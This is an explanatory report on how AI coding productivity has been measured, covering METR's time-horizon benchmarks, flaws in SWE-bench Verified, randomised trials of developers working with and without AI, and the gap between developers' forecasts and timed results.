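OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 for two other reasons, described in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which is called contamination, and some of the tests were faulty. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

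When a test rejects a correct fix, the model appears to have failed because the task was too long. A time horizon calculated from such tasks would therefore be wrong even if every task duration were exact.

### METR's results in November 2026

By May 2026, the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks were nearly too easy to measure models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added more open-ended tasks, and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set. It found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. In January, METR had estimated that the time horizon of models released since 2023 was doubling every 131 days, or growing about sevenfold a year.

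On coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They are also improving on work that is hard to score, but people still do better on some of it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

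Timing people on tasks gets harder as time horizons grow. Two attempts at each of fifty 30-hour tasks would take 3,000 hours, more than all the baselines in the original study combined, and many attempts would fail. People also often have to grade the results of long tasks, because a program can't check everything that makes a large piece of work good.

### Why a horizon is not a time saving

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works or how much time it saves a developer. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. But a developer also has to describe the task, check the result and deal with failures, and the horizon doesn't include that time.

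An agent with a given time horizon can save one person time and slow another down on the same task. Suppose the task would take a contractor two hours, and an agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing it. Describing the task and checking the result takes 15 minutes, and if the agent fails, the person does the whole task by hand. With the agent, the contractor needs 75 minutes on average (15 plus half of 120), which is 38% less than without it. A maintainer who could do the same task in 20 minutes needs 25 minutes on average (15 plus half of 20), which is 25% more.

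A 50% success rate can include some tasks that a model always completes and others that it always fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who could recognise the first group and hand over only those tasks would avoid most of the failures.

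Benchmark tasks are also less messy than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals, irreversible mistakes and the need to coordinate with others. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For tasks of the same length, each additional point lowered models' success rates by about 8 percentage points.

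*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with figures for work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure these horizons.

Measuring how much time AI saves requires timing people while they use it. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. Nobody in the study worked without AI, so this speedup only compares the two models.

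## Timed experiments in which everyone does the same task

One way to measure how much time AI saves is to give everyone the same programming task, randomly assign who may use AI, and time both groups. METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5 used this design, except that both groups had AI. Because the task is the same, neither group gets easier work, but with only a few dozen people in each, one may still have more fast developers by chance.

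### Results with the tools of 2022 to 2024

The best-known experiment of this kind took place in May and June 2022. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 freelancers through the website Upwork to write a toy web server in JavaScript. The server only had to read a request as text and return the right response, such as the contents of a file or an error code, and didn't have to handle real network traffic. The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to use GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, and gave them a one-minute video about it. The other 50 worked without Copilot but could search the web as usual. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub, which makes Copilot, or for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

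The clock started when a participant opened their own copy of the starting code and stopped when a submission first passed all 12 automatic tests. Thirty-five people in each group completed the task and a closing survey. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, or a speedup of 1.3x to 9x. Four people, all without Copilot, took more than five hours, but the result held when the researchers left them out.

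These averages exclude 10 people with Copilot and 15 without. If they dropped out because they were struggling, the 56% figure is probably too low, because the group without Copilot lost more of its slowest members.

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) started from the web-server task and designed one closer to daily work at Google. In the summer of 2024, 96 engineers there had to add a service that logs messages from an invented product. They started with ten files and 474 lines of unfamiliar code, and had to change the program, its build files and its tests. Half used three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and one that edits code in response to a written request. The other half switched these features off.

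The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes the others took. The paper's main estimate is 21% less time, because it uses the logarithms of the times and adjusts for differences such as seniority and daily hours of coding. Its 95% interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so it doesn't rule out that AI made no difference. Individual times ranged from 4 minutes to four and a half hours, and fewer than 50 engineers finished in each group, so the 18-minute difference between the averages has a margin of error of about 24 minutes.

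The first part of *Echoes of AI* also found that developers finished faster with AI, but it did not randomly assign who used it. Between October 2024 and January 2025, developers added a feature to a Java web application that searches for recipes. Those who preferred working with AI used it, mostly Copilot, ChatGPT or the code editor Cursor. The median time for their 39 solutions was 30.7% shorter than for the 37 solutions written without AI. For developers who habitually used AI, the saving estimated with a statistical model was 56%.

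People who like AI tools may be better at using them than the average developer, in which case these savings overstate what developers in general would see. The AI group also contained more Java beginners, which would make the measured savings too small. About half of the participants in *Echoes of AI* did not finish in one sitting, so the researchers replaced most of their recorded times with the participants' own estimates, to the nearest half hour. A developer who expects AI to save time could easily remember the session as shorter than it was.

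Most other experiments from these years found savings too. *Echoes of AI* describes one at ANZ Bank in which about 100 people solved algorithmic exercises in Python 42% faster with Copilot. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reviews the controlled experiments. Several found faster completion, while a few found no significant difference or a lot of time spent checking the AI's output.

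Researchers disagree about why the savings vary so much. Paradis and colleagues think they found a smaller saving than the 2022 experiment mainly because its Upwork freelancers were a more varied group than their Google engineers. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares the 2022 result with METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down, and attributes the difference to task complexity. Both explanations are plausible, but each pair of experiments differed in people, task and tools, so neither comparison can show which of these caused the difference in results.

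The experiments also don't settle whether developers' experience affects how much they gain from AI. Peng and colleagues found that less experienced programmers gained more, but the pattern was weak enough to be due to chance. Paradis and colleagues found even weaker evidence that more experienced developers gained more.

### Whether passing the tests means the work is finished

Peng and colleagues paid freelancers more for finishing sooner, from $20 for those who needed more than 150 minutes to $160 for those who finished within 30. Participants could read the 12 tests, and nobody reviewed their code afterwards, so they had little reason to fix anything the tests did not check. If code written with AI needs more correction later, this set-up makes the time saving look larger than it is. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study code quality.

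The second part of *Echoes of AI* directly tests whether saving time with AI makes the code slower for the next developer to change. The researchers had 75 new developers add another feature to solutions from the first task without using AI, this time randomly assigning each developer code written with or without AI. The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it. The 37-minute difference could easily have arisen by chance, since its 95% interval runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more for the code written with AI.

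The experiment found no sign that AI-assisted code takes longer to change. But it can't rule out a moderate slowdown, such as 38 extra minutes (a fifth more time), because this part had fewer developers than the 128 the researchers had planned for. It also covers only one small change, made soon after the original work.

Researchers can also check whether faster work is worse by scoring it against rules that participants haven't seen. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, did this with 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had Aider, a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets of code, so they had to write or adapt the program themselves. The students knew what the game had to do but didn't see the 15 rules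 that the researchers used to score it. Those with the agent finished sooner and their games satisfied more of the rules, so they did not gain speed by doing worse work.

However, the agent users understood their own code less well, scoring much lower on questions about it. In a second task, everyone had to extend their game with only the chatbot for help. The agent users were no quicker than the others, although they had started with better code. A developer who has to maintain the program may therefore lose some of the time the agent saved.

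### Problems with the group that works without AI

Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a restricted chatbot partly because people told to work without AI often use it anyway. Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) reports this problem in a trial for a research programme at Anthropic, which develops Claude. In the first pilot, 35% of the participants told to work without AI pasted the instructions into an AI tool. In the second, about 25% still used AI despite stricter warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

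This kind of cheating makes AI look less useful. If AI cuts a one-hour task to 30 minutes and 35% of the comparison group secretly uses it, that group averages 49.5 minutes instead of 60. The measured saving then falls from 50% to 39%.

In the main trial, 52 developers did two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The assistant could see their code and would write complete solutions to both tasks if asked. This group was still not significantly faster than the other half, and it scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz about the library.

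One reason is that many people didn't ask the assistant for the solutions. Shen and Tamkin found that most AI users asked for explanations, and some spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. The four who delegated everything to it averaged 19.5 minutes, faster than any other pattern of use, but did badly on the quiz. The average therefore depends on how people used the assistant as well as on what it could do.

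The 35-minute limit also made any time saved with AI look smaller than it was. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and none of the AI users did. Someone who would have needed 50 minutes was counted as taking 35, which lowered the average for the group without AI.

In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI users were faster. Recordings showed that some people without AI were struggling with ordinary Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the main trial. The hints gave everyone some of the help that AI would have provided, and the main trial found no clear difference in speed. The pilot was small, so chance may explain part of the change. But a few lines of instructions can plausibly determine whether a trial of this size shows that AI saves time.

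Participants' familiarity with their tools also affects the measured saving. The freelancers in 2022 were new to Copilot, and five of those assigned to it started without having set it up, which probably made the measured saving too small. The Google engineers without AI had switched off features of their normal editor. Anyone who relied on those features may have been slower than a developer used to working without them, which would make the measured saving too large.

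Comparisons of light and heavy users within the AI group are also hard to interpret, because developers who are stuck tend to ask for more help. In sessions at one firm, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) found that moderate use of either Copilot's suggestions or its chat shortened tasks, while heavy use, or using both, helped less. Difficult work could produce the same pattern even if heavy use did no harm.

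### How the choice of task affects the result

The web-server task suited AI unusually well. Its full description was a comment in the file where participants wrote their code, so Copilot could use the requirements in its suggestions. Simple web servers are also a common exercise, and the model behind Copilot had probably been trained on many of them. By contrast, a bug report in a large project rarely describes everything the developer needs to know, and the fix may depend on decisions nobody wrote down.

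AI also tends to save more time when developers don't know the code. METR's contractors were much slower than the project's maintainers because they had to learn the code first. An AI tool can shorten that learning, but maintainers have little of it left to do. Nearly everyone in a set-task experiment is new to the code, so the results apply better to a new employee than to someone who has worked on a program for years. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) similarly concludes from several trials that savings are concentrated in well-defined tasks and among people with less context.

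Short tasks can make AI look worse, however, because writing a request takes time even when the job is small. One of Shen and Tamkin's participants might spend six minutes writing a single request, which is nearly a third of a 20-minute task but only about 1% of a working day.

Adding participants to a set-task experiment also can't show how much the time saving would vary across other programs. The interval of 21% to 89% for the web server reflects differences between people, because there was only one task. With 10,000 freelancers the interval would be very narrow, but it would still describe the saving on that one server.

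Peng and colleagues argue that developers' productivity is hard to measure and that a standard task lets researchers measure it precisely. Studies in which developers bring their own work use more realistic tasks, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that these studies have been small, with 16 to 19 participants. A set task can also resemble real work. Paradis and colleagues based theirs on what Google engineers regularly do, and most participants in *Echoes of AI* agreed that the tasks were like their past work. Still, Paradis and colleagues concede that real problems often have no obvious or definitive solution, and that keeping the task under three hours limits how far the result applies.

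### What coding agents change

The savings measured between 2022 and 2024 are now history, because much more capable tools have replaced the ones participants used. As late as May 2026, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) observed that every study in its review of AI's effects on productivity had tested autocomplete or chat. Newer experiments do include agents, but they often lack a group that works without AI:

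| Experiment | Published | AI used | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 2023 | Copilot autocomplete | No AI |
| Paradis and colleagues | 2024 | Three features in Google's editor | No AI |
| *Echoes of AI*, first task | 2025 | Mostly Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor | No AI, by preference |
| Shen and Tamkin | January 2026 | Chat with GPT-4o | No AI |
| Balepur and colleagues | July 2026 | Aider, an agent, with GPT-4.1 | Restricted chatbot |
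| METR's pilot | 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |

Two other studies from 2026 provide little evidence of how much time AI saves. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), ten experienced developers did a series of timed web tasks, but all of them had Copilot, so the study had no comparison group without AI. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) included 62 people with AI and 14 without it. The AI users completed more of each task within the 25-minute limit, which shows that AI helped but not how much time it would have saved on the whole job.

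Repeating the old experiments with current agents would probably produce much larger savings, but the figures would be harder to interpret because they would depend mainly on how much checking the researchers required. An agent could very likely write the toy web server from its description alone. If a developer needed ten minutes to read the instructions, start the agent and submit the result, the 161-minute task would show a speedup of 16x. Spending another ten minutes reading the code would cut the speedup to 8x.

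## A randomised trial on developers' own projects

Professional developers often work on the same program for years, and METR's trial of February to June 2025 measured AI's effect on that kind of work. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects, who completed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. The tasks averaged two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI.

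On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years and made 1,500 commits, or recorded changes, to its code. The projects were on average ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. They included scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Peng and colleagues had paid their freelancers more for finishing sooner, but Becker and colleagues decided against bonuses because developers might have split up tasks or lowered their standards to earn them.

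On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor, which has autocomplete, a chat and an agent. METR provided subscriptions and a short training session. The models were mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, among the best available at the time.

### One task from start to finish

One of the tasks was a bug in stdlib, a JavaScript library. A function that splits text into sentences turned "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into three sentences, two of which were just an exclamation mark. The task went through six steps:

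1. **Listing.** The developer put the bug on a list of planned work, with a short description.
2. **Estimating.** The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it.
3. **Coin flip.** The result was "no AI", which also ruled out AI autocomplete but not search engines.
4. **Work.** The developer fixed the bug and submitted a pull request. METR asked developers to record their screens as they worked.
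5. **Review.** Another developer on the project usually reviews the change.
6. **Time report.** The developer reported 24 minutes of work before the review and none after it.

Developers left out any time they spent waiting for a review.

Developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it, so they couldn't choose AI for the tasks that suited it. Each developer worked both with and without AI, so one unusually fast person would lower the average time for both conditions.

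Random assignment determined only whether a developer was allowed to use AI on a task. The researchers watched 44 usable recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, and in about one in six the developer never prompted a model. In 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed, the developer used it anyway. Such departures would make AI's measured effect smaller, but they can't make a time saving look like a slowdown.

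### How the regression works

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression, a formula fitted to all 246 tasks at once:

$$\log T = a + b \cdot \text{AI} + d \cdot \log F + \text{error}$$

*T* is the total working time on a task, before and after review. *F* is the developer's forecast of the time *without* AI, which exists for every task, including those the developer went on to do with AI. The other terms work as follows:

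- *a* sets the general level of the times.
- *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, so *b* is the difference AI makes to the logarithm of the time, for tasks with the same forecast.
- *d* describes how closely actual times follow forecasts. If *d* is 1, a task with twice the forecast takes twice as long on average. If *d* is 0.8, it takes about 1.7 times as long.
- The error is everything else that made a task faster or slower than expected, such as a second bug hidden behind the first.

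Undoing the logarithm turns *b* into a percentage. A *b* of about 0.174 corresponds to a 19% slowdown, because *e* to the power of 0.174 is about 1.19. METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as +2% to +39%. It extends further above 19% than below because it is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, at 0.174 ± 0.155.

The forecasts account for task difficulty, and they can do this even if they are badly biased. Suppose developers always forecast half the time a task needs without AI. Tasks with a forecast of 30 minutes then take 60 minutes without AI and, if AI adds 19%, 71 minutes with it. The regression compares these two groups, so it still estimates the 19% increase. The constant *a* accounts for the halving, and if developers overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, *d* accounts for much of that bias.

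Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so forecasting errors differ between the groups only by chance. A developer who already knew that a task was a "no AI" task might have forecast a longer time for it, and tasks with equal forecasts would no longer have been equally hard.

Forecasts also have to rank tasks reasonably well to be useful. Their correlation with actual times was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. If the correlation is also about 0.6 on the logarithmic scale, the forecasts explain a bit over a third of the variation in times. Using them would then make the estimate of AI's effect about as precise as having 50% more tasks and no forecasts.

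### Why the raw difference is 34%

On average, tasks with AI took 34% longer than tasks without it, a much larger slowdown than the regression gives.

Part of the gap arose because the coin flips gave the AI group slightly harder tasks. Of the completed tasks, 136 were in the AI group and 110 in the other. Developers had forecast that, without AI, the AI group's tasks would take 116 minutes on average and the other group's 106. A difference of this size easily arises by chance, but it makes AI look worse than it was. Dividing out this difference reduces the gap from 34% to about 22%.

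The rest probably comes from the use of logarithms, which give the longest tasks less influence. Becker and colleagues also sorted each group's tasks from shortest to longest and compared them position by position. The AI group was slower at nearly every position, so a few very long tasks don't explain the slowdown itself.

### Which developers and tools the 19% describes

The estimate is an average for experts working on code they knew well, with the tools of early 2025. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March, before Claude Opus 4 came out. Newman (2025) adds in *Not So Fast* that none of the developers had adopted Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, two coding agents that were then very new.

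Becker and colleagues warn against applying the figure to most developers. They say it doesn't rule out large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also thought better AI might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects.

### Checks on the estimate

Many things can go wrong between a coin flip and a reported time, so Becker and colleagues repeated the analysis in different ways:

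| Version of the analysis | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | +19% |
| Without 25 early tasks that used a different randomisation method | +20% |
| Recording length instead of reported time | +25% |
| Reported time for those same recorded tasks | +24% |
| Extreme assumptions about missing review times | +14% and +23% |
| Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | +24% |
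| Only developers who finished every task | +21% |
| Only developers who finished every task without AI | +42% |

Measuring times by the length of the recordings, instead of by developers' own reports, hardly changed the result. This addresses the most obvious worry about self-reporting, that developers who wanted AI to look good could have reported shorter times when they used it.

About 12% of the tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the study, so nobody knew how long their corrections would take. Becker and colleagues filled each gap with the average for its group, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. They then tried assuming that every missing review would have taken an hour in one group and no time in the other, and tasks with AI still took longer whichever group was given the hour. Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a guide to the public data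 for statistics students, says that the researchers began to record correction time only halfway through the study. That would leave more than 12% of the tasks without a recorded time, but it would matter little because Newman reports that the time before review alone gives a similar result.

Unfinished tasks are a more serious threat. If developers gave up on hard tasks when they had no AI but persisted when they had it, the finished tasks in the AI group would be harder. Developers left seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it. They deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task turned out to be too hard (11 tasks) or no longer mattered (5). The developers said these decisions had nothing to do with AI, and the researchers agreed after reading through the tasks.

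The +42% in the last row comes from leaving out three developers. Leaving out everyone with any unfinished task brings the figure back to +21%. With only 16 developers, subgroup estimates can change a lot by chance.

None of these checks accounts for everybody knowing which tasks allowed AI. Developers might have tried harder without it, to outdo it. Newman argues that such enthusiasm would have worn off over the weeks, whereas the slowdown didn't fade. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a person can stay competitive for 15 tasks.

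### Where the time went

The researchers paid people to watch 143 hours of recordings, 29% of all the hours worked, and label what the developers were doing at a resolution of about ten seconds. After faulty recordings and cases of cheating were removed, 74 tasks and 84 hours remained.

With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that would be about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleanup and 5 minutes of waiting.

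Developers were also idle for longer with AI. Newman suggests that waiting for the AI made them lose concentration, and one developer said they spent the waiting time on Twitter. After adjusting for the longer tasks, Newman found that developers spent about the same amount of time on testing and on managing files and versions with and without AI.

These shares describe the shorter tasks best. The labellers started with short recordings because they took less work to label, and according to Newman, many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing. So the labelled recordings show what kinds of work AI added and removed, but not exactly how those changes add up to the 19% slowdown.

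### Why AI made these developers slower

Developers didn't have to use AI, but Becker and colleagues think they kept using it despite the slowdown because they believed, both before and after the work, that it was helping. The researchers looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and judged five likely: this optimism, the developers' familiarity with the code, large codebases, unreliable AI output and unwritten knowledge.

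Developers' familiarity with the work is the explanation for the slowdown that the trial's data support best. In the second half of the study, developers rated how well they knew each type of task and how much documentation they would need. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on those they could do without documentation. Their comments also fit this explanation. One developer was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone records a change) for the first time, and thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said that a maintainer of a very specialised part of the code would always do better than the agent.

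The evidence on large codebases comes mostly from developers' comments. They described the AI making odd changes in unrelated parts of a project, which they then had to find and remove. Most projects in the trial were large, so it allows little comparison with small ones.

The AI's output was often not good enough to keep, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor. Every developer reported having to modify AI code, 56% often had to make major changes, and 75% read every line. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the code away and starting again by hand.

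Part of the reason is that experts know things about a project that nobody has written down. One developer gave the example of a line of code that looks unnecessary but has to stay because older data, which the model had not been given, depends on it. Becker and colleagues also had early results from agents working alone with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the same projects. The agents often got the core of a change right but left out tests or documentation, or broke the project's style rules. A maintainer would send back many of these changes even though they would pass a benchmark that only checks whether the code works.

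In an interview for Engineering Enablement's *Unpacking METR findings*, Quentin Anthony, who took part in the trial with a project called GPT-NeoX, describes how the extra time builds up. In Anthony's example, a developer who has spent 30 minutes failing to get usable code out of a model can either start again by hand or spend another 30 minutes hoping the model will produce it. Anthony's rule is to stop after ten minutes.

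AI made Anthony faster, but it slowed developers down on average, which was a surprise. Anthony thinks the result depends more on whether the task suits the model than on the codebase or the developer. Documentation, tests and tidying up existing code suited the models of 2025, but writing new kinds of functions often didn't. The trial offers some support for this, since AI didn't slow developers down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most.

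All of these explanations are tentative. The trial had enough tasks to estimate one overall effect, but splitting them into groups leaves few in each. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes, a few of which were likely to fit the data by chance, and they warn against relying on any single one.

### Sixteen developers and one trial

The lower end of the confidence interval is only 2%, so small changes in method could bring it to zero. The standard calculation treats the 246 tasks as independent, but tasks done by the same developer may resemble each other. Two methods that allow for this gave similar intervals. A third, which repeatedly redraws both developers and tasks at random from the data, gave a somewhat wider one.

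Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, thinks the intervals mean little in any case. Developers chose the order of their tasks after the coin flips, and the order can affect the times, for example because people get tired or learn something from one task that helps with the next. The regression also assumes that AI has the same proportional effect for everybody. Recht would have preferred a plain report of the average times and their spread, along with the data.

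Tiredness would bias the comparison only if it affected one group of tasks more than the other, for example if developers did their "no AI" tasks first, while they were fresh, and left the others for later. No developer reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues concede they can't rule it out.

On the second point, Recht is clearly right that the effect varied, since about a quarter of the developers were faster with AI. The regression can still estimate the average effect across developers. METR has since published the data, and Reinhart suggests models in which each developer has their own AI effect, but those individual effects are very uncertain with only about 15 tasks per person.

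Another trial with other people and projects might also find a different effect. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* treats the measured effect as the sum of three parts: the average effect across all the trials one might run, a difference specific to this trial, and chance. A single trial can't show how large the second part is, so the analysis takes its size from collections of medical and economic trials, and also tries a much vaguer assumption about it.

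The probability that AI slows developers down on average across such trials is between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumption. Under one assumption, the average effect could plausibly be anything from 55% less time to 193% more. The estimate for METR's own 16 developers falls by only one or two percentage points. So the trial is fairly good evidence that AI slowed these developers, but much weaker evidence about anyone else. How much weaker depends on whether results vary as much across AI trials as across medical ones, which nobody knows.

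### Experience with Cursor

More than half of the developers had never used Cursor before. The programmer Simon Willison argued that AI tools are much harder to learn than people expect, and that the trial mainly measured developers while they were still learning.

Nate Rush, who led the trial with Becker, replied that some earlier experiments had found savings among people with no more experience of their tools than these developers had. He added that over 90% of the developers had used language models before, and that most outside reviewers had worried about prompting skill rather than experience with Cursor, which is easy to learn for anyone used to the editor it is based on. He also argued that testing only heavy users could show a larger saving even if AI were no more useful, because those users may have become worse at working without it.

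Developers showed little sign of getting faster with AI as they gained experience. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made no real difference to the result, and neither did experience up to about 50 hours with Cursor. Beyond 50 hours, AI saved roughly 25% of the time, but that estimate comes from a single developer.

After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed this developer down, so adding their tasks to the group with over 50 hours moves the group's estimate from a 25% time saving to roughly zero. Two people are too few to settle the matter either way, and Rush accepts that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn.

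### Small tasks and too much AI

METR asked developers to break up large jobs, ideally into pieces of two hours or less. The developers said the resulting tasks were smaller than usual but otherwise normal work. Becker and colleagues can't tell whether the smaller tasks made AI look more or less helpful, because both AI and experts do better on small, clearly defined tasks.

Work that takes an expert two hours would take an outsider longer. METR had found that outside contractors needed many times as long as maintainers for small fixes. Even if they needed only twice as long for longer tasks, a two-hour task in this trial would take a contractor four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes, measured roughly in contractor time, so it would have failed at most such tasks on its own.

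Some developers may have used AI more than they normally would because they were in a study about AI. Newman reports that 70 tasks came from developers who said they had used AI as normal, 119 from developers experimenting with it, and 57 from developers using it as much as possible. So over 70% of the tasks came from developers who weren't using AI as they normally would. Those who used AI as normal had a smaller slowdown, but they weren't faster than without AI. The difference between the groups is too uncertain to show that overuse was a cause of the slowdown, though several developers thought it had slowed them down.

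Developers might also have done more with AI than the task required. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they were allowed to use AI, though this difference could be due to chance. The additional lines can be extra tests or features, or just long-winded code. Developers who said that AI had made their tasks grow were slowed down less than the others, whereas we would expect them to be slowed down more if the extra work explained the slowdown.

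Some of the developers may have preferred working with AI even if it slowed them down. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor. One said that tasks felt like less effort with AI, though another noticed no difference.

People who relied heavily on AI may have avoided the trial, because joining meant giving it up for about half of their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment in early 2025, but one participant said afterwards that they would probably not take part again for that reason. A second trial began in August 2025, but METR considered its results unreliable because so many developers were reluctant to take part for the same reason.

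## Developers' forecasts of AI time savings compared with the clock

In a few studies, developers estimated how much time AI saved and were also timed. Their estimates can be badly wrong in either direction. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers expected AI to save time and still believed afterwards that it had, although it had slowed them down. In the 2022 web-server experiment, developers seem to have underestimated a large saving.

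### What people expected in early 2025

Before the coin flip for each task, Becker and colleagues asked developers to forecast how long it would take without AI and how long it would take using AI "to the best of your ability". After the study, each developer answered one question about AI's effect on their speed across all their tasks. They entered 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if twice as slow, and 1 if it had made no difference.

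The researchers also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result. These experts read a description of the developers, the projects and the design, and METR offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer. For a task that would take an hour without AI, the answers translate as follows:

| Source | Change in time with AI | A 60-minute task takes |
|---|---|---|
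| Economics experts' prediction | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' recollection | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The experts' forecasts were further off than the developers'. METR had told the experts that 25% of the developers had used the code editor Cursor before, when the true figure was 44%. But this mistake should have made them expect a smaller saving, so it doesn't explain why their forecasts were too high.

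It is more certain that developers overestimated AI's time savings than that AI slowed them down. They forecast a 24% saving, which would be far too optimistic even if AI added only 2% to task time, the lower end of the confidence interval.

Comparing the average forecast and actual times shows where the forecasts went wrong. Becker and colleagues report the average forecasts for both groups of tasks. The actual averages below are approximate, calculated from the overall average of two hours per task and the 34% raw difference between the groups.

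| Average, in minutes | 136 tasks with AI allowed | 110 tasks without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for working without AI | 116 | 106 |
| Forecast for working with AI | 87 | 82 |
| Actual time | about 135 | about 100 |

When developers worked without AI, their forecasts were about right on average, or slightly too high, which matches older research on small software tasks. When they could use AI, the tasks took about 55% longer than they had forecast. Their optimism was therefore specific to working with AI, so it doesn't cancel out when someone compares the two forecasts.

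The wording of the question may have contributed to the optimism. Many developers, when asked for an estimate, give the time a task would take if everything went well. Of the two forecast questions, only the one about working with AI included the phrase "to the best of your ability", which encourages that kind of answer. However, the recollection question didn't include the phrase either, and the answers to it were nearly as optimistic.

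### Ranking tasks and judging AI are separate skills

The same forecasts distinguished long tasks from short ones fairly well. Their correlation with actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so there is no sign that AI made tasks harder to rank. The essay *ai developer productivity*, a psychologist's critique of the trial, argues that developers' ability to rank tasks deserves more attention than it got, because sorting tasks by effort is an important part of planning.

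Developers can rank tasks well and still misjudge AI's effect, because each correlation covers only one group of tasks. Measuring AI's effect requires comparing the two groups.

Ranking tasks by length is also easier than judging AI's effect because tasks differ so much in length. In the AI group, the forecasts for working without AI averaged 116 minutes, with a standard deviation of 80. A task one standard deviation above that average is more than five times as long as a task one below it, while AI changed the average time by a factor of only 1.2. A developer can therefore easily tell that one task is much longer than another without being able to detect a 20% change in either.

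Developers also had some idea of where AI would help more. Becker and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by how much time developers had forecast AI would save. AI did not slow developers down in the top group, where they had forecast savings of at least 33%, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. The groups are small, so this is only suggestive. But a developer choosing which tasks to give to AI could reasonably start with those where they expect the largest saving, even if they don't trust the size of the forecast.

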